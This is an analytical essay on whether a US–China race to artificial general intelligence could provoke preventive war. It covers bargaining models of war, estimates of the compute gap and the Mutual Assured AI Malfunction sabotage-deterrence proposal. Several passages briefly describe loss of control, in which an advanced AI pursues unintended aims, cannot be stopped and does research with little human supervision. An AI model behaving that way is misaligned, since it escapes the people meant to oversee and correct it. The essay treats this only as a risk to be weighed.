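# Preventive War and the Race to Artificial General Intelligence

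## Preventive war, and why AI raises the question

A preventive war is one that a state begins to keep a rival from growing stronger, when the rival is not about to attack. Thucydides traced the Peloponnesian War to the growth of Athenian power and the alarm this caused in Sparta, and scholars have argued about shifting power as a cause of war ever since. In recent years, some of them and some AI researchers have asked whether advanced artificial intelligence could shift power so far and so fast that a state would go to war rather than accept the change.

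In the scenario at issue, two powerful states are developing advanced AI, and one pulls ahead with a lead that looks likely to grow. Its government promises to use the technology peacefully, but the trailing state has no way to hold it to that promise once the lead has become overwhelming. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, and it is central to the bargaining model of war. The trailing state therefore has to decide while it still has options. It can try to catch up, bargain, accept the risk of permanent subordination, sabotage the leader's project, or attack. A scheme called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is meant to turn the threat of sabotage into a deterrent.

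In most of this literature, the United States is the leader and China is the rival. Some of the arguments change if those roles are reversed, or if the rival is Russia. Russia's nuclear arsenal matches the American one, but its AI industry is far smaller, so it has much less hope of catching up.

### Prevention, preemption and the security dilemma

A preemptive attack is one a state makes because it believes the other side is about to strike. For example, on 5 June 1967 Israel destroyed most of the Egyptian air force on the ground. Egypt had moved troops into Sinai, sent away the United Nations peacekeepers and closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli shipping, and Israel's leaders thought war was close. Historians still dispute whether Egypt meant to attack, but the Israeli leaders' belief makes the case preemptive.

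The American invasion of Iraq in March 2003 was preventive. President George W. Bush argued that the United States should not wait until the threat from Iraqi weapons programmes was imminent. After the invasion, American inspectors found no stockpiles of banned weapons and no active nuclear programme, so the growing danger that had been the main argument for war did not exist. The Bush administration called its policy "preemption", and many writers on AI likewise use "preemptive" when they mean preventive.

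A preempting government thinks that peace has already failed and wants to strike first, while one considering preventive war could have peace today, perhaps for years, but would give it up because it expects to be worse off later. An attack on a rival's data centres to stop it from building a better AI system would normally be preventive. It would come closer to preemption if the attacker believed that the rival's AI was about to disable the attacker's nuclear forces. In Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection from the research institute RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage warns that a state in that position might feel an overwhelming need to strike first.

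Neither side has to want a war for any of this to happen. The political scientist Robert Jervis's *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (1978) gives the standard explanation. Many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer also make other states less safe. They respond in kind, and everyone can end up more frightened than before, even if nobody had aggressive plans. Jervis argued that the severity of this security dilemma depends mainly on whether attacking is easier than defending and whether other states can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. The dilemma is worst when attack has the advantage and the two kinds of preparation look alike.

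AI's civilian and military uses are hard to tell apart. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, point out that the two are deeply integrated and often functionally identical. A foreign intelligence service that watches a large data centre being built cannot easily tell whether the owner plans to design medicines or cyberweapons there. Analysts disagree about whether AI will favour attackers. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites some who fear that it will, for instance by helping attackers invent biological weapons, and others who expect countermeasures to hold.

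### Why a lead in AI might compound

The technology these writers worry about, artificial general intelligence (AGI), does not exist yet, or at least not in full. AGI is an AI system that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks, though definitions differ on how capable it must be. Rendall and colleagues require it to match the most competent humans. The contributors to the RAND collection, who were free to choose their own definitions, mostly required human-level performance across a general range of valuable tasks, with some autonomy. Superintelligence is AI that is vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks.

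An intelligence explosion, meaning rapid AI progress driven by AI systems that improve AI, might lead quickly from one to the other. Rendall and colleagues describe several feedback loops that could drive it. AI systems can write the software and run the experiments that produce the next generation of AI systems. They can also help design better chips and manufacture more of them. Success also brings in investment, which pays for more research and hardware. Rendall and colleagues think the first loop has arguably begun, because coding agents now do so much AI engineering.

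A short head start can matter much more in AI than in tank production. If two countries each build a thousand tanks a year and one starts a year early, it stays a thousand tanks ahead. After a decade it has ten thousand tanks against nine thousand, and the difference hardly matters. Now suppose that two countries' AI capability follows the same rising curve, with one country three months behind. If capability doubles every year, the leader is always about 19 per cent ahead. If AI-driven research cuts the doubling time to one month, the same three months put the leader ahead by a factor of eight, even though the follower has not slowed down.

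The lag in months could also grow if the leader has more computing power to run its AI researchers or keeps its best systems for its own use. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, a paper on how the United States might reassure its rivals, Patell and Guest (2026) consider it a real possibility that a small American lead would grow much larger.

Estimates of how fast the curve might rise are guesses, some of them informed. Rendall and colleagues quote a 2025 paper in which William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse consider a century's worth of technological progress in a decade likely if AI development continues without an agreed slowdown. At that pace, a three-month lead would equal two and a half years of ordinary progress. Rendall and colleagues also cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts, more than half of whom gave at least even odds that technology would advance over ten times faster within five years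 of AI outperforming people at most tasks. So the idea is not a fringe one among specialists, though their answers can't be checked against experience because no such transition has happened.

Sceptics raise several objections to the argument. David Thorstad, in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2025), argues among other things that good ideas become harder to find as a field advances, so each round of improvement may yield less than the last. Others, Rendall and colleagues report, accept that new weapon designs might come quickly but note that somebody must still procure and build the weapons and fit them into working organisations. And if the follower can steal the leader's methods or train its own models on the output of the leader's, the lag shrinks however steep the curve of improvement is.

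A compounding lead matters for war because it might become a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough for its holder to get its way against all rivals and to keep that position indefinitely. Between nuclear powers, the main obstacle to such an advantage is the secure second strike, meaning nuclear forces that can still retaliate after an enemy's best attack. Whether any AI system could overcome such forces is seriously disputed, and Patell and Guest themselves think it "not at all clear" that a decisive strategic advantage will be possible. But their argument does not depend on that, because a government that merely believes its rival is close to such an advantage may be tempted to act, as the United States acted in 2003 on a belief about Iraq. By the same reasoning, a government that expects to catch up soon has less reason to risk war.

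### The American lead in late 2026

The United States is a few months ahead of China in publicly available models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses an index that puts models from different years on a common scale. On 3 December 2026, the best public model, Claude Fable 5.2 from the American company Anthropic, scored 368. The best open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, was Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, which scored 337. An American model had reached that level 93 days earlier.

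The gap was 64 days when Moonshot released Kimi's weights on 4 November, and it has grown since only because time has passed without a better open model. Raschka leaves out whatever the laboratories have built but not released, which a worried intelligence service would most like to know about. Kimi looked closer still on another index. Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that it scored 55 points at its launch in October, second only to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 58, though Fable 5.2 had not yet come out.

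Other estimates of the gap are longer. AEI, a Washington think tank, reported testimony at a hearing in spring 2026 that put China about seven months behind. The gap also varies by skill, and it has been wide in at least one skill of military interest, cyberattack. Shen (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reported a British and American study in which Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, scored 32.2 per cent, against an average of 76.2 per cent for the top American models.

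The American lead in computing capacity is much larger. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026), of the research group Epoch AI, studied a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia that is among the largest AI data centres in China. They counted the cooling units visible in satellite images to work out how much power the buildings could use, and estimated from Huawei's sales which chips were inside. They put the site's capacity at the equivalent of 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a common yardstick, with a 90 per cent interval from 36,000 to 141,000. The largest AI data centre in the world, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much capacity, and Cottier and Bye expect Horinger to remain far behind until at least 2028.

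A single pair of sites may not represent two countries, but chip production points the same way. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) multiply the number of chips each company makes by the performance of each chip, and find that Huawei will produce about one twenty-fifth of Nvidia's total computing power. They think Huawei is unlikely to catch up by 2030, because American export controls block its most important ways to expand.

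Chinese laboratories have access to more than Huawei's chips, however. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reports that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. That is about five times the power capacity of the AI buildings at Horinger, and Nvidia's chips do more computation per watt than Huawei's. If the 1.5-gigawatt figure is roughly right, estimates based on Huawei's output alone greatly understate Chinese computing capacity.

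Smuggled chips also help explain how China can be so far behind in hardware and so close in models. Parekh (2026), in *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse*, also points to Nvidia chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres just outside China, and to distillation, the practice of training a model on the outputs of a better one. In November 2026 the American government and AI companies moved against all three. Parekh expects the American lead to grow from three to six months to nine months, and Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, gives nine months as the upper end. These forecasts concern measures that are only a few weeks old. Yew and Wen (2026), however, suggest in *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* that China's rapid construction of power plants could help it narrow the gap.

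How much a lead of three to nine months matters depends on whether the lead compounds. An essay from the think tank Brookings calls a difference of mere months a dead heat for all practical purposes. That seems fair if progress continues at its historical pace, but it could be badly wrong in an intelligence explosion.

The United States and China may not be running the same race. Another Brookings paper finds that Chinese laboratories are more interested in efficiency, adoption and physical applications of AI, partly because they lack the chips for anything else. Rendall and colleagues see no clear public sign that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, though they think it may feel compelled to try if Americans keep insisting that a race is on.

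### The dangers to compare

Two catastrophes dominate the debate. One is a war provoked by the race, either because a state that fears permanent subordination attacks while it can, or because an act of sabotage escalates. A war between the United States and China could become nuclear. The other catastrophe is that a hostile rival gets to AGI first. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from a company with a commercial stake in the contest, gives an American version of this fear, that authoritarian governments could use AI to repress their citizens on an unprecedented scale and to alter the balance of power among nations. Officials in Beijing could have the same fear about the United States. Patell and Guest use the word "trampling" for what those officials might fear, which is that the United States would use its advantage to threaten China's survival as a state.

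Policies that reduce one of these dangers can increase the other. If a government slows its AI development to avoid frightening its rival, the rival may overtake it. Speeding up to stay ahead may give the rival a reason to attack.

The third danger is loss of control, in which an advanced AI system pursues aims its makers did not intend and cannot be stopped. It makes the comparison harder because it could turn either country's victory into a disaster for both. It would also give a state a motive for sabotage even if it completely trusted the other government's intentions, since it might not trust that government's engineers. Researchers disagree about whether racing makes this danger more or less likely. Rendall and colleagues expect a race to take time and money away from safety research. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who urged the United States to compete hard, argued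 in 2024 that a comfortable lead would let the country slow down at the critical moment and use part of that lead to get safety right.

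## The view that racing to AGI invites attack

The comfortable lead that Aschenbrenner hopes for might provoke China to attack the United States. The safer the lead made Americans feel, the more reason China would have to strike before it became permanent. People who hold this view rely on a theory of war that political scientists developed without AI in mind.

### War as a failure of bargaining

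Wars destroy lives and wealth, so some peaceful division of whatever two states are quarrelling over would leave both better off than fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon asked why states sometimes fail to agree on one. They may bluff about their strength or resolve, so that each misjudges what the other would accept. Even if they agree on all the facts, they may fail because of a commitment problem, since no world government exists to enforce the deal. A large, fast shift in power can create such a problem.

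Suppose two equally strong states are dividing a stake worth 1 today and further stakes worth 9 in total over the years to come, and one of them is about to become much stronger. If the declining state fights now, it has a 50 per cent chance of winning the whole 10 and loses 1 in the fighting either way, so war is worth 4 to it. After the shift, it would have only a 5 per cent chance of winning the remaining 9. Its expected winnings would then be 0.45, less than it would lose by fighting, so the stronger state could concede nothing and meet no resistance. The declining state can therefore get at most 1 from peace, by receiving all of today's stake, so it fights now.

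Both states can foresee this, and it leaves both worse off. An even split of everything, today and later, would give each 5 instead of 4. The rising state would promise such a split, but once strong it would have no reason to keep the promise.

If the cost of the war rises to 6, fighting is worth −1, which is worse than conceding everything forever, so the declining state stays at peace. With these odds, it would fight at any cost below 4.

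Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gives the general condition. Let B be the value today of everything the states have to divide, now and later. M₁(t) is what the rising state could secure by fighting now, M₂(t) is what the declining state could secure by fighting now, and M₁(t+1) is what the rising state could secure by fighting one period later. The discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, converts next period's values into today's. Bargaining breaks down if

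δM₁(t+1) − M₁(t) > B − [M₁(t) + M₂(t)]

The left side measures how far power shifts in one period. The right side is the bargaining surplus, the amount the two states together save by not fighting. War occurs when the shift is larger than the surplus.

In the example, B is 10 and δ is 0.9. If war costs each side 1, each could secure 4 by fighting now, and the rising state could secure 8.5 a period later, which is worth 7.65 today. The shift is 3.65 and the surplus is 2, so they fight. If war costs each side 6, the shift is 4.15 and the surplus is 12, so they do not fight. Powell's condition for war is a little harder to meet than the simple comparison of 4 with 1, because it allows for the largest promise the rising state could credibly make. In the first case, that promise would raise the value of peace to 2.35, still well below 4.

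Nuclear weapons matter in this theory because the case for preventive war depends heavily on how destructive the war would be. In one version of the model, war destroys a fraction d of everything at stake, and the shift in power raises the rising state's chance of victory by Δ. If both states care enough about the future, the declining state attacks when Δ(1 − d) > d. Since Δ cannot exceed 1, no shift in power would justify a war that destroyed more than half of what was at stake, as a nuclear war might. This limit holds only if war would be just as destructive after the shift as before it. If superintelligence let its owner win with almost no destruction, the limit would disappear, because the owner could later demand nearly everything. The declining state would then fight any war that it expected to be better than subordination.

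Fearon stresses that the declining state fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, whether or not it also fears an attack. He cites the Gulf War, in which Iraq was never going to invade the United States but would have gained a great deal of bargaining power from controlling Gulf oil. Similarly, Chinese leaders could feel sure that the United States would never attack and still expect to lose every later dispute, including those over Taiwan and trade. Good intentions in Washington would not help much, because in Fearon's model the stronger state will have an incentive to press its advantage even though the states understand each other's motives perfectly.

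Better information does not necessarily prevent war either. Powell points out that Britain moved towards war in 1939 as it became more certain of what Hitler wanted, because it was learning that it faced an opponent it would rather fight than satisfy.

Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) object that the theory does not explain how fighting could solve the commitment problem, short of wiping out one of the states. This gap matters for AI because the winner in the worked example takes everything permanently, which a strike on data centres would not achieve. The victim could rebuild, probably angrier and better defended, and a year or two later the attacker would face the same shift in power again. The attacker would gain some time, which is valuable if it is close to catching up but much less so otherwise.

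### Why the case for racing implies a danger of attack

Advocates of racing say that the United States must build superintelligence first because whoever does so will dominate everyone else. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept this for the sake of argument and consider what it means for the country that is losing. Their reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. The first state to build superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage. For that to be true, the technology has to bring a sudden leap in military power, since rivals could match a gradual improvement or interfere with it in time. It also has to undermine nuclear deterrents.
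2. Governments know this and care above all about survival. A government that did not know it would have no reason to race.
3. A nuclear-armed rival will therefore regard an American superintelligence project as a threat to its existence.
4. The rival has to act before the project succeeds, because afterwards it would have no means of deterring the United States.
5. It may think it can act without starting a nuclear war, by attacking data centres or chip factories with cyberweapons, conventional weapons or even tactical nuclear ones.

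Katzke and Futerman consider three ways the United States might race without being attacked, and find none of them convincing. China might not understand what superintelligence means, but then the United States would not need to race against it. The United States might hide its progress, but foreign intelligence services could watch the project's energy use, supply chains and researchers' movements. Or China might think its own chances of winning were good enough that attacking was not worth the risk. For that, the race would have to be so close that the United States had no time to spare for safety. It also would not restrain Russia, which has little hope of winning.

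Even a rival that can keep up may eventually find the expense too great. Powell describes this as a separate cause of war, in which a state may attack because deterring its enemy year after year costs more than trying to eliminate the threat. In 1953, President Dwight Eisenhower worried that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorship.

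Tighter security does not solve the problem and may make it worse. If Chinese spies can steal the leading American models, the lead shrinks and the race has achieved little. If they cannot, China loses a way of keeping up without violence and has more reason to use force. Moving the whole project to a few guarded sites would also make it easier to destroy.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, add that the danger of attack makes dominance harder to achieve. They doubt that any single step in AI capability would let a state control rivals one step behind. A state at capability level 30 might dominate one at level 15, but to get that far ahead it would have to pass through a long period in which rivals could still steal its models, sabotage its data centres or bomb them. They also warn that an American push for AGI could draw China into the race.

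One weakness in the claim that the same beliefs justify racing and predict an attack is that attacking requires more confidence in those beliefs. A race costs money, and much of what the money buys is useful anyway. A government might sensibly race on a one-in-five chance that superintelligence will be decisive, but it would be reckless to start a war with a nuclear power on those odds. Katzke and Futerman are right that the case for racing implies some danger of attack, but the size of that danger depends on how sure the rival is that superintelligence will be decisive.

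### Routes to war

The bargaining model applies most directly to a deliberate strike. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over an activity that looks harmless. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and they think either state might take a similar risk to stop the other from gaining a decisive advantage.

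A government that thought a nuclear war not worth fighting could still decide to strike if it thought the strike probably would not cause one. Suppose that in the worked example the declining state loses 1 if its attack stays limited and 6 if it escalates. The state would attack if it put the chance of escalation below 60 per cent. The numbers are invented, and a real government would probably want better odds, but the example shows why Katzke and Futerman suspect that the option of a non-nuclear attack makes war more likely.

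In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, though it was already in a conflict with the United States. Some of the most explicit discussion of preventive strikes concerns a scenario in which China is ahead. In *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), published by the Washington think tank CNAS, its researcher Jacob Stokes wrote that in some circumstances the American government should consider military strikes on the data centres behind a Chinese AGI system, including strikes before China had finished building it. He added that officials would have to weigh the risk of a general war. The OECD classes the proposal as a hazard in an entry in its AI incident monitor, *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026).

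Sabotage looks safer than bombing, so a worried government might well try it first. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect that AI companies may eventually use their own systems to find and fix security flaws so well that cyberattacks stop working. A state that had counted on sabotage would then have to choose between missiles and giving up. It might also fire at the wrong place if it mistakenly believed that its rival was training its most advanced system in a particular data centre. That mistake is more likely if the rival has started to hide its work. The victim of sabotage might overreact too, since a government that found foreign hackers in its AI laboratories would have to wonder whether they were also in its military networks.

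A war over AI might also begin in Taiwan. The island produces a large share of the world's advanced chips, American AI companies depend on them, and China claims the island as its own territory. Rendall and colleagues expect an AI race to worsen the tension and make a crisis there more likely to end in war. They do not explain how, but one fairly clear mechanism involves American export controls. These already keep the best chips from most Chinese buyers, so if fighting or a blockade stopped Taiwan's chip factories, the United States would probably lose more than China. That imbalance would weaken one of China's reasons for leaving the island alone and strengthen America's reasons for defending it.

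Closing the factories would be a slow way to stop an imminent superintelligence, though, because the chips already in American data centres would keep running. China's claim to Taiwan is also much older than the AI race. If a war broke out there, historians might never agree on how much AI had to do with it.

Finally, a war could start because one or both sides misjudged who was ahead. Governments can count aircraft and missiles, but they have no comparable way to measure AI capability. Rendall and colleagues think that two states might go to war with each expecting to win, or that one might enter a confrontation unaware that hackers had already compromised its forces. Fearon describes a similar misjudgment in 1904, when Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan and so refused to compromise. The Japanese chief of staff put his country's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked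 at once. Japan could not correct the Russians' mistake, because they had no reason to believe its claims, and explaining how it planned to win would have spoiled the plan. A state with a secret AI capability would have the same problem, since rivals could not take the capability into account without learning about it, which would let them start to copy or counter it.

The most dangerous misjudgement would be about nuclear forces. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that AI might make it much easier to find an enemy's missiles and submarines, and that even the impression of this ability could push nuclear powers towards hair-trigger alert. These powers would fear preemption, but Powell shows that preemptive war has the same structure as preventive war. A state that holds its fire gives its opponent the advantage of striking first, which amounts to a sudden shift in power.

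Slowing the race would not necessarily reduce these misjudgements. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that the danger lies in the ambiguous period before AGI, and that faster development could make relations more stable. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) calls it "genuinely open" whether faster AI competition makes a great-power war more likely, because the answer depends on whether AI helps attack or defence more and on whether the race ends in stable deterrence. Both are fair objections to the view that war is the natural end of a race, but they do less to answer the commitment problem, because Fearon's declining state attacks when it can clearly see what is coming.

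### What a government would have to believe

None of these routes requires that a decisive AI lead be possible. A government only has to believe that it is, just as belief in Iraq's weapons was enough in 2003. If a government attacks and succeeds, nobody may ever learn whether it was right.

A government also does not have to be certain that power will shift before it chooses war. In the worked example, if power does not shift, the two states will go on dividing the later stakes evenly. Peace, including all of today's stake, is worth 5.5 to the declining state if there is no shift and 1 if there is. If war costs 1, it is worth 4, so the state fights if it thinks the chance of a shift is greater than one in three. If war costs 3, the state has to be nearly 80 per cent sure.

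Patell and Guest list three things that a rival of the United States might doubt: that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States is on course to get one, and that it would use it to threaten the rival's survival. If a government gave the first a 60 per cent chance of being true, and each of the others a 60 per cent chance if the ones before it were true, it would put the chance of all three at about 22 per cent. That is below the one-in-three threshold, so it would not attack. Fearon's reasoning would remove the doubt about intentions, because a stronger state has an incentive to press its advantage whatever it intends today. The chance of the remaining two is 36 per cent, just above the threshold. The numbers are only illustrative, but they show how much a decision to attack can depend on whether promises of good behaviour are credible. Patell and Guest note that estimates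 of the real danger vary dramatically, with a RAND study at the low end.

Whether leaders believe in AGI strongly enough to act is the most doubtful part of the argument. Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction because nobody has experienced it. Government behavior so far suggests that they are right, at least for now. In 2025 Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum observed that governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced AI, that researchers still moved between countries, and that many leading models were free to download. States that thought their survival was at stake would hardly have allowed this. The United States has also loosened its export controls several times, for example by letting Nvidia ship its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. A government that expected the winner of the race to rule the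 world would not let its rival buy such chips. The American measures of November 2026, however, suggest stronger belief in AGI.

Katzke and Futerman cite a war game in which states losing a race to transformative AI regularly turned to direct military conflict. The game took the technology for granted, so although it is some evidence of what people do once they believe in a decisive lead, it is a poor guide to whether real leaders will believe in one.

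There are signs of belief as well. Rendall and colleagues quote President Donald Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and a congressional commission proposed a Manhattan Project for AGI in 2024. Trump may have meant little more than commercial success, but an intelligence analyst in Beijing cannot be sure of that. Patell and Guest report that Chinese military researchers treated the work of Google DeepMind, which built the superhuman Go-playing system AlphaGo, as an extension of American state power. They may also read private laboratories' more ambitious statements as government policy, such as the call by Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, for democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority".

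Leaders could also change their minds quickly. Rendall and colleagues think a state would be especially likely to risk war if the other side's AI systems were clearly undergoing an intelligence explosion. So scepticism in Beijing may offer real protection today, but it could fade just as the American lead began to grow in earnest.

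## The view that threatened sabotage can keep the peace

If Beijing came to believe that an American lead would be decisive, it could try to sabotage the American AI project instead of going to war. If Washington expected that, it might decide not to race. This is the idea behind Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang set out in *Superintelligence Strategy* in March 2025 and revised that April. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was then head of Scale AI, which prepares data for training AI.

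### How the threat would work

On this view, a state that is behind in the race has its survival at risk whether or not its rival can control the superintelligence it builds. If the rival keeps control, it can dominate everyone else. If it loses control, the system may threaten everyone, including the people who built it. The trailing state therefore has a reason to disable the project whatever it thinks of the rival's intentions. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics of the scheme, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) add that even the rival's allies would have good reason to worry about a loss of control.

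They worry most about an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research entirely on their own. They think this is the most likely way for a lead of a few months to become an overwhelming one. It is also a likely way to lose control, since people would supervise very little of the work. Hendrycks and Khoja even say that a bid for dominance through superintelligence could count as an act of war, which would make sabotage a form of self-defence.

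A state that wanted to stop such a project would climb an escalation ladder. It would start with espionage and move on to covert sabotage, then to cyberattacks it made little effort to hide, and then to physical attacks on data centres. Further escalation would mean hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. Starting with milder measures gives the victim a chance to back down and, as David Abecassis notes in *Refining MAIM*, an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), lets the attacker find out whether those measures are enough.

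If the threat works, little sabotage takes place, because each government expects that its rivals would ruin a bid for superintelligence and so doesn't make one. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes much the same arrangement, which it calls the "threat of sabotage", and says the world may end up there by default. The arrangement would be stable only if each side could see enough of the other's work and do enough damage to it.

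*Superintelligence Strategy* includes a chart of how an American "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence, like the one the congressional commission proposed in 2024, might end. The outcome depends on whether China sabotages the project, whether the project outpaces China's, whether its managers keep control of the recursion, and whether they get a superweapon out of it. On one path, nobody sabotages the project and the United States keeps control but gets neither superintelligence nor a superweapon. The balance of power barely changes, yet Beijing condemns the attempt as a severe escalation. The paper describes extreme escalation as the typical result of such a project and omnicide, the killing of everyone, as the worst. How typical escalation would be depends on how likely each branch is, and a reader who thought Beijing unlikely to notice or care would not find the chart very alarming.

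Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think governments and companies will have to work to maintain deterrence. They want governments to explain their escalation ladders in advance, so that the victim of a small cyberattack would recognise it as a warning about AI rather than the start of a war. They want companies to build large data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. They also want transparency, including inspections that AI could help carry out, because a government that can check what a rival's data centre is doing has less reason to attack it on suspicion.

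Hendrycks and Khoja also ask states not to harden their projects against sabotage in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. Delaney's article for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, suggests that a supporter of MAIM might therefore not want AI companies to reach the highest level of cybersecurity, which is meant to keep out even the most capable states. With weaker security, foreign governments could monitor the companies' work and rely on hacking instead of missiles. But *Superintelligence Strategy* also calls for keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists. A company would have to secure its models against criminals while leaving them within reach of Chinese intelligence, which would be difficult.

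### A forecast and a recommendation

MAIM is partly a claim about how states will behave and partly a claim about how they should. The descriptive claim is that states in the race already face the threat of sabotage, or soon will, because they can disrupt each other's projects and have strong reasons to do it. In *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, an article for TIME, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang wrote that they expected MAIM to become "the default regime" as nations recognized the possibility. The normative claim is that governments should strengthen this deterrent because the alternatives are worse. Either claim could be true without the other. States might constantly sabotage each other and make the world more dangerous, or MAIM might be an excellent arrangement that no government adopts.

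Delaney breaks the descriptive claim into three premises, with the United States in the lead, and puts a rough probability on each:

1. China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (about 70 per cent).
2. If so, China will take action that delays American AI development by at least six months (about 60 per cent).
3. If both of these hold, the United States will back down rather than risk a world war (about 60 per cent).

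Multiplying the three probabilities gives about 25 per cent. This includes cases in which China attacks first and the United States backs down afterwards, so the chance that threats alone would keep the peace must be lower. The same probabilities also imply a 17 per cent chance that China sabotages the American project and the United States does not back down. For every three cases in which MAIM works, there are about two in which it leads to a confrontation that neither side is willing to end. Delaney's probabilities are personal judgements, and a reader could easily differ by 20 points on any of them. But a reader would need to be very confident in the third premise to see such a confrontation as a remote possibility.

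For the normative claim, Delaney compares three futures. Sabotage might lead to a nuclear war. It might instead lead to a negotiated slowdown, which would allow more time to make AI safe and bring about a future that the United States and China share. Or China might do nothing, and the United States would race to superintelligence alone.

People who accept this comparison can still disagree about MAIM, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a future dominated by the United States, with its AI under control, is worth 1, a future shared with China is worth 0.8, and nuclear war and loss of control are each worth 0. If the United States racing alone has a 50 per cent chance of producing controllable AI, racing is worth 0.5. If a slowdown raises that chance to 75 per cent and leads to a shared future, it is worth 0.6 before counting the risk of war. MAIM is then better than racing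 if its risk of nuclear war is below about 17 per cent.

Somebody more pessimistic about safety might put the two chances at 10 and 30 per cent, and should then accept MAIM even with a 58 per cent risk of war. Somebody who keeps the original chances but values a future shared with China at only 0.6 should reject MAIM even if it carried no risk of war.

These disagreements lead to opposite policies. Delaney suggests that supporters of MAIM might want to make China more aware of the dangers of a race to superintelligence and prepare war plans for halting a rival's project. People who prefer that the United States race might want to harden its data centres, reassure China about American intentions and promise severe retaliation for any sabotage. Both groups should want better ways to verify an agreement, because either might need an agreement.

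Delaney expects similar dynamics if China leads and the United States does the sabotaging. The strikes on Chinese data centres that Stokes discussed for CNAS would fall near the top of that ladder. Russia cannot compete in AI, so Delaney thinks it may have more reason than China to resort to sabotage. It also has no leading AI project for the United States to threaten in return, so the United States would have to threaten something else to deter Russian sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja concede that a country in Russia's position might prefer outright preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models.

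### How MAIM differs from MAD

The arrangement has less in common with mutual assured destruction (MAD) than its name suggests. Under MAD, either of two nuclear powers could destroy the other even after being struck first.

| | MAD | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| Target of the threat | The enemy's society | The rival's AI project, and other things only if milder steps fail |
| Timing | After a nuclear attack | Before the rival's project succeeds |
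| Aftermath | Both countries are in ruins | The victim can rebuild and try again |
| Vulnerability | Both sides stay vulnerable because neither can destroy the other's second strike | Both sides stay vulnerable only while they leave their projects exposed |

The most important difference between MAD and MAIM is timing. MAD threatens retaliation, but AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* points out that MAIM has no retaliatory strike at its core. Hendrycks and Khoja call the sabotage "preemption", though it is preventive, and compare it to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. But Iran is an easier target than China or the United States because it has no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

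A state with a secure second strike can hold fire when its radar shows incoming missiles until it is sure the attack is real, because some of its own missiles will survive. But if a state relying on MAIM waits too long, its rival may finish building a superintelligence and become impossible to stop. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a 2026 essay for RAND, says that MAIM therefore inverts the logic of MAD. In his account, the nuclear peace depended on neither side being able to gain from a first strike, while MAIM institutionalizes first strikes.

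A false alarm would probably do far less harm under MAIM than under MAD, since it might destroy a data centre, whereas a nuclear false alarm could kill hundreds of millions of people. The threat of sabotage is also easier to believe, because carrying it out would not be suicidal as long as it stayed limited. But a threat that a state can carry out with little harm to itself may not frighten its target very much.

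Mutual vulnerability is also harder to maintain under MAIM than under MAD. Nuclear powers have sometimes tried to escape MAD but failed, because hiding a few submarines is easier than finding all of them. Nothing similar keeps a state's AI projects open to attack. Every improvement in the state's cybersecurity, even one made for commercial reasons, weakens its rival's threat of sabotage.

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, list further features of MAD that MAIM lacks. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, and the victim can see it coming and knows who launched it. A bid for superintelligence might be gradual or hidden, and the victim of sabotage might not know whom to blame. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that they meant the comparison with MAD only as a teaching aid. They say that their scheme does not depend on retaliation, and that it does not depend on attribution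 either, because the prospect of sabotage can deter a state that does not know who would carry it out.

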